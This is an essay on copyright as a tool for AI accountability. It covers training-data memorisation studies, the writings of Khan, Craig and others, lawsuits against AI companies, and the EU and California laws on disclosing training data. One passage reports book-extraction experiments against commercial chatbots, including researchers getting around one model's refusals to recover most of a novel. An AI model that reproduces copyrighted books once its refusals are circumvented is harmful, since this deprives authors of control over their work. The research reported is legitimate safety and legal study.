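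The figure Sy Damle gave at the 2023 Copyright Office session, 0.03 percent of 350,000 images, matches an experiment by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They chose 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 images from each caption and found 109 near-identical copies. A model is most likely to memorise duplicated pictures, so the rate for ordinary pictures is probably even lower, which would help Damle's argument. But the test looked for near-identical copies, so it would have missed a recognisable character in a new pose.

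On text, Damle told the session that it would be "almost impossible" for a language model to produce something substantially similar to a particular work. Later experiments showed this was wrong. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models that anyone can download. They gave each model the first half of short passages from books and calculated how likely it was to produce the second half word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing this for 42 percent of the passages from the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the figure was 0.13 percent.

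An average over all books would hide that difference. The results for most books in the study were closer to those for Kadrey's than to those for Harry Potter, which helps explain why Meta's expert in *Kadrey* could not get more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book out of Llama. J. K. Rowling would have a much stronger claim that the model contains a copy. But the study measures what a model has memorised, and few people would type in half a passage from a novel to get the rest.

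Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, including Cooper, later tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They supplied the opening words of a book and kept asking for more. With Harry Potter, they recovered about 77 percent of the text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 percent from Grok 3. They recovered about 96 percent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after using a trick to get around its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent. These models are now well out of date, and the sample was only thirteen books, some of them very famous. Still, the experiment shows that companies' safeguards varied widely, which supports Khan's view that a court should look at decisions inside the company. It doesn't show how often customers receive copied text, since hardly anyone uses a chatbot to read a novel this way.

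Sag argues in his brief that courts should judge outputs "under realistic conditions", which requires records of real use. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers can search those conversations for their own articles, which outside researchers cannot do. They should find copied sentences fairly easily, but close paraphrases will be harder to count because the lawyers will disagree about which ones infringe.

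## What copyright can and cannot do for AI accountability

To hold an AI developer to account, a person has to find out what data the company used and who decided to use it, and then get a remedy if the decision did harm. A copyright suit can help with all of this, but mainly for people who own copyrights. The publishers suing OpenAI can search ChatGPT users' conversations because they own copyrights and can afford a long lawsuit. Someone who thinks a chatbot repeats slurs about her religion has no such right. Khan was writing about people in that position before she wrote about generative AI and fair use.

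### What went into the model

Copyright owners can obtain a developer's training records through a lawsuit. Much of that evidence stays confidential between the lawyers, though some reaches the public. The *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement produced a list that authors could search for their own titles. The list covered only pirated books with registered copyrights, not everything Anthropic had trained on.

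People who own no copyright cannot use this route. Carys Craig, who teaches law at Osgoode Hall in Toronto, points out in *The AI-Copyright Trap* (2025) that the same copyright rules cover a comic strip and a photograph of a patient's wound. Whoever took the photograph, or their employer, normally owns the copyright. If the photograph turns up in a dataset, the clinic might be able to sue for infringement, but the patient could not.

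A list of copyrighted works also would not show how a model is likely to behave. At the U.S. Copyright Office session in April 2023, Khan cautioned against "equating copyrighted works with less or more bias." She said that creative works embed views about communities whatever their copyright status, and that a model's output will entrench or reproduce what is in its inputs. Earlier in the session, Betsy Rosenblatt had warned that training only on public domain works would perpetuate bias and outdated ideas.

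The law professor Amanda Levendowski had made a fuller version of Rosenblatt's argument in 2018. Levendowski thought fear of lawsuits pushes developers towards data that is easy to get and legally safe, such as very old books or the emails of Enron employees, which a US regulator had published. Such data overrepresents some kinds of people, so a broad reading of fair use could reduce bias by letting developers train on more of what people write now.

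Khan is right about any single work, but the copyright status of a whole collection does reveal something about its contents, because copyright depends on age. US copyright has expired on books published before 1931, and a model trained only on those would learn that period's attitudes toward women and colonised peoples. Newer data can be biased too. In July 2021, Khan described in *Contextualizing ‘Open Data’ and AI* how OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Researchers found that prompts containing the word "Muslim" led it to write about violence. Fair use can make better data legally available, as Levendowski hoped, but it does not require companies to use that data.

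The AI art paper that Khan co-wrote recommends compulsory disclosure of training data, which many artists want. AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) reports a survey in which over 80 percent of respondents thought developers should have to disclose in detail the artworks they used. Half did not ask for payment, though they strongly opposed for-profit companies benefiting from their art. Copyright litigation serves these artists poorly because it mostly offers money.

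Lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. Stability AI was open about the datasets behind Stable Diffusion and became one of the first AI companies that copyright owners sued. The Center for Art Law's *Generative AI and Transparency of Databases and Their Content* (2024) notes that the company's November 2023 paper on a later model, Stable Video Diffusion, gave no information about the sources of its training data. The lawsuits may not have caused this omission, but they gave AI companies a reason to disclose less. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

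Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and another author of the AI art paper, has compared undocumented datasets to a restaurant dish whose cook can name only some of the ingredients. Craig finds the comparison compelling up to a point, but says ingredient lists protect the diner, not the farmer. She accepts that there may be good reasons to make developers disclose more, but doesn't count crediting every author among them. She also warns that a full list could expose people whose Reddit posts or Flickr photographs are in the data.

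The privacy warning is a good reason not to publish millions of names. The point about farmers is weaker, because a farmer knows about the sale. An illustrator may not know that a company has copied her work, and she cannot object until she finds out.

### Who made the decisions

A lawsuit names a defendant and allows the plaintiff's lawyers to question the defendant's employees under oath. This partly does what Khan asked the Copyright Office to do, which was to identify the people and companies responsible at each stage. But the questions have to relate to copying, and many of the decisions that worry Khan are unrelated to it.

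Khan's main example is ImageNet. In the 2021 essay, she reports that some of its labels associated people's faces with words such as "wrongdoer", and that developers used the dataset to train systems for surveillance and identifying military targets. Evox, which sells photographs of cars, is suing Stanford over ImageNet. The case may reveal how the researchers collected pictures, but the court has little reason to ask who chose the labels for people.

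Khan discusses accountability measures that do not depend on copyright. She wants designers and engineers to "show their work" by explaining the motives and routines behind their classifications. She points to a proposal by Gebru and others that curators complete a datasheet for each dataset, answering questions such as whether the dataset identifies particular groups of people. She also wants the law to clarify what curators, and the websites that host their datasets, owe to the people affected.

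Khan doubts that making a dataset open solves much of the problem, even though anyone can then inspect it, writing that "openness is as egalitarian as the infrastructures it operates on." Disclosure of how companies use ImageNet might lead to an audit or a lawsuit in the United States, but a person in a country with weak privacy law and no auditors could read the same disclosure and be unable to act on it. Khan's example is Clearview AI, an American company that sold facial recognition tools to state agencies in the United Arab Emirates, where the law discriminates against LGBTQ people. American courts were then considering Clearview's liability under US free speech law, and Khan could not see how their rulings would help someone under surveillance abroad.

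This is a fair criticism of openness as a safeguard, but secrecy would usually be worse for the same people. The privacy audit of CommonPool was possible because outsiders could download the dataset. Widder, Whittaker and West later made a different criticism in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, arguing that loose claims about openness divert attention from how few companies dominate AI. Khan is concerned with the people in the data, who could remain powerless even if the industry had many more companies.

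### Who gets a remedy

Copyright is useful for AI accountability because few other laws that apply to training data put as much financial pressure on developers. A US court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, without proof of how much the owner lost, provided the owner registered the work in time. The possibility of such awards across hundreds of thousands of books helps explain why Anthropic settled.

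The same rules exclude many people AI may harm, including artists whose style a generator imitates. A community whose songs or designs are openly available online may also have no claim. Copyright usually requires an identifiable author and eventually expires, but a community may have shaped a song over centuries.

Khan wrote a white paper on traditional knowledge for Creative Commons in 2018. In the 2021 essay, she argues that a community can lose control over the meaning and use of its art or music when the work is openly licensed. People online also mislabel traditional knowledge as public domain. In an unfinished project on open data, described in her CV, Khan says many potential harms to marginalised groups are "not directly mapped onto existing IP and privacy law frameworks." Some of these groups appeal instead to "data sovereignty", roughly the idea that a community should govern the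 data that comes from it.

That is the closest Khan comes, writing alone, to a general statement about copyright's limits. The nine-author AI art paper is more explicit. In passages that Craig quotes, it finds "gaps in the law" over social and economic harm to artists and describes some problems as "beyond the scope of fair use considerations." Khan's fair use abstract promises guidance on where fair use is critical and where it "may be counterproductive." Khan's position can be described as treating copyright as useful but incomplete, since none of these passages rejects it as a tool. Micaela Mantegna openly rejects it in *ARTificial*, a *Yale Law Journal* Forum essay on why copyright is "not the right policy tool" for generative AI.

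Her talks fit that description. In February 2024 she spoke at Northwestern on "Aligning Fair Use and AI Governance", and in March she gave a talk at Harvard called "Copyright and AI Governance" as well as the one on lessons from the lawsuits. The titles suggest that she looks to copyright disputes for ideas about regulation, but they don't show which ideas she found there.

### Craig's copyright trap

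Craig thinks critics of AI who turn to copyright are making a mistake, and she discusses the AI art paper by name. She agrees with the paper that image generators are not artists and that working artists are suffering real harm. But she objects to its call for regulation to stop organisations training image generators on people's content without consent, because she thinks this would override limits on copyright that protect the public from corporate control of culture. She also thinks training is not infringement, since a machine does not receive a work as communication.

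Her practical objection is that the money would go to the wrong people. Publishers and platforms often own or control the rights, so a freelance journalist or a Reddit user may gain nothing when a company licenses their writing. The payments would also be small. The first release of Stable Diffusion required 2.3 billion images, so a $1 billion fund split equally would pay about 43 cents per image. Craig also expects licensing to favour the richest developers and the best-known sources, which would leave marginal voices out of the data and make bias worse. Sy Damle, speaking for investors in AI at the Copyright Office session, similarly warned that new costs would lead to closed models that are "hard to investigate."

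Part of Craig's argument supports Khan. Many artists now demand "consent, credit and compensation", which Craig traces to an initiative on the use of traditional knowledge in fashion and textiles. She thinks the formula suits an Indigenous community whose designs a clothing company wants to use, but not every author in a dataset of billions of texts. She favours dedicated legal protection for Indigenous knowledge, and for other harms she would use privacy, competition, labour and tax law. In *The Copyright Trap and AI Policy*, an episode of the podcast AI lab TL;DR, she supported regulating training data at the input stage and suggested taxing big technology companies to fund the arts. Khan also wants attention to the input stage, so they differ mainly over how much to rely on copyright.

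The best reply to Craig is that copyright already exists, while most of her alternatives need new legislation. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, whom she quotes, report that many artists and activists see copyright as "one of the few tools left to demand accountability" from the technology industry. An opening speaker in Silicon Flatirons' *Generative AI and Copyright Conference Transcript* (2023) went further, saying copyright is often the "only functional law of the internet." The *Bartz* settlement partly supports this reply, because about $3,000 a book is far more than the tiny payments Craig predicted. But Anthropic was paying for piracy, and under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought and scanned one copy of each book would owe the authors nothing more for the training.

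At the same Colorado conference, Levendowski called copyright "a really robust hammer to hit some nails." She suggested that courts deciding fair use should weigh a technology's public harms as well as its public benefits. This fits her 2018 argument if fair use is broad for tools that reduce bias and narrower for tools that do damage. Her suggestion would bring some of Khan's concerns into copyright cases, but only copyright owners could raise them. A newspaper might tell the court about racist outputs, but it could drop the subject as soon as OpenAI offered it a licence.

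Rebecca Tushnet's prediction that few works will count as copied inside a model gives a narrower reason for caution. The owners of famous characters and bestsellers would gain most from the theory that models contain copies. This implication is similar to that of Craig's article, whose abstract Tushnet (2024) posted on her blog in *Reading list*, though she need not agree with it. An obscure illustrator can still sue over copies that the company made before or during training, whether or not the model memorised her picture, but that claim would face the dispute over fair use.

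In *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025) propose settling that dispute with a new "learnright", which would give copyright holders an exclusive right to license their works for AI training, in addition to their existing rights. They argue that machines should be treated differently from human readers because AI systems process vast amounts of material far faster and more cheaply. The proposal would help artists with distinctive styles, who could charge for training on their work even though they could not stop AI systems from imitating their style.

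Craig's earlier article contains the main objection, that getting value from someone's work does not by itself create a duty to pay for it. Pasquale and colleagues expect the market to produce reasonable payments because AI can learn from many sources, but that abundance would let a developer refuse almost any one author's price and train on someone else's work. They also say that AI may displace millions of workers, yet a learnright would pay only those who hold copyrights. An employer that owns the transcripts of a call centre worker's calls could sell them, and the worker would get nothing.

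### Disclosure laws in practice

Legislatures have so far gone further on disclosure than on payment. The EU AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2, 2027 to meet it for older models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

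The Commission's template, published in July 2025, requires companies to name the large public datasets they used. For material they scraped themselves, companies must list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies, but they do not have to list individual works. An illustrator who posts on a large portfolio site may learn that a company scraped the site, but not whether it took her pictures. If she posts only on her own small site, she probably won't learn whether the company scraped it.

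California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train their generative AI systems. It covers systems that have been released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and are offered to Californians. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data contains copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. It must also state whether the data includes personal information, which makes the law relevant to people who own no copyright. But a person cannot learn from that statement whether her own information is included.

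The California statute sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the statute in December 2025, arguing among other things that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. How much companies must disclose will depend on what counts as a high-level summary. If a company can comply by saying it used publicly available web pages, some of them under copyright, an illustrator will learn little beyond what she could have guessed.

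Neither law requires a company to name the people who chose the training data, explain their choices, or pay artists for training on their work. A summary that names an artist's portfolio site could still help her start a copyright suit, in which she could demand the detailed records. The patient in the clinic's photograph could read the same summary but would need a privacy claim to pursue the matter.
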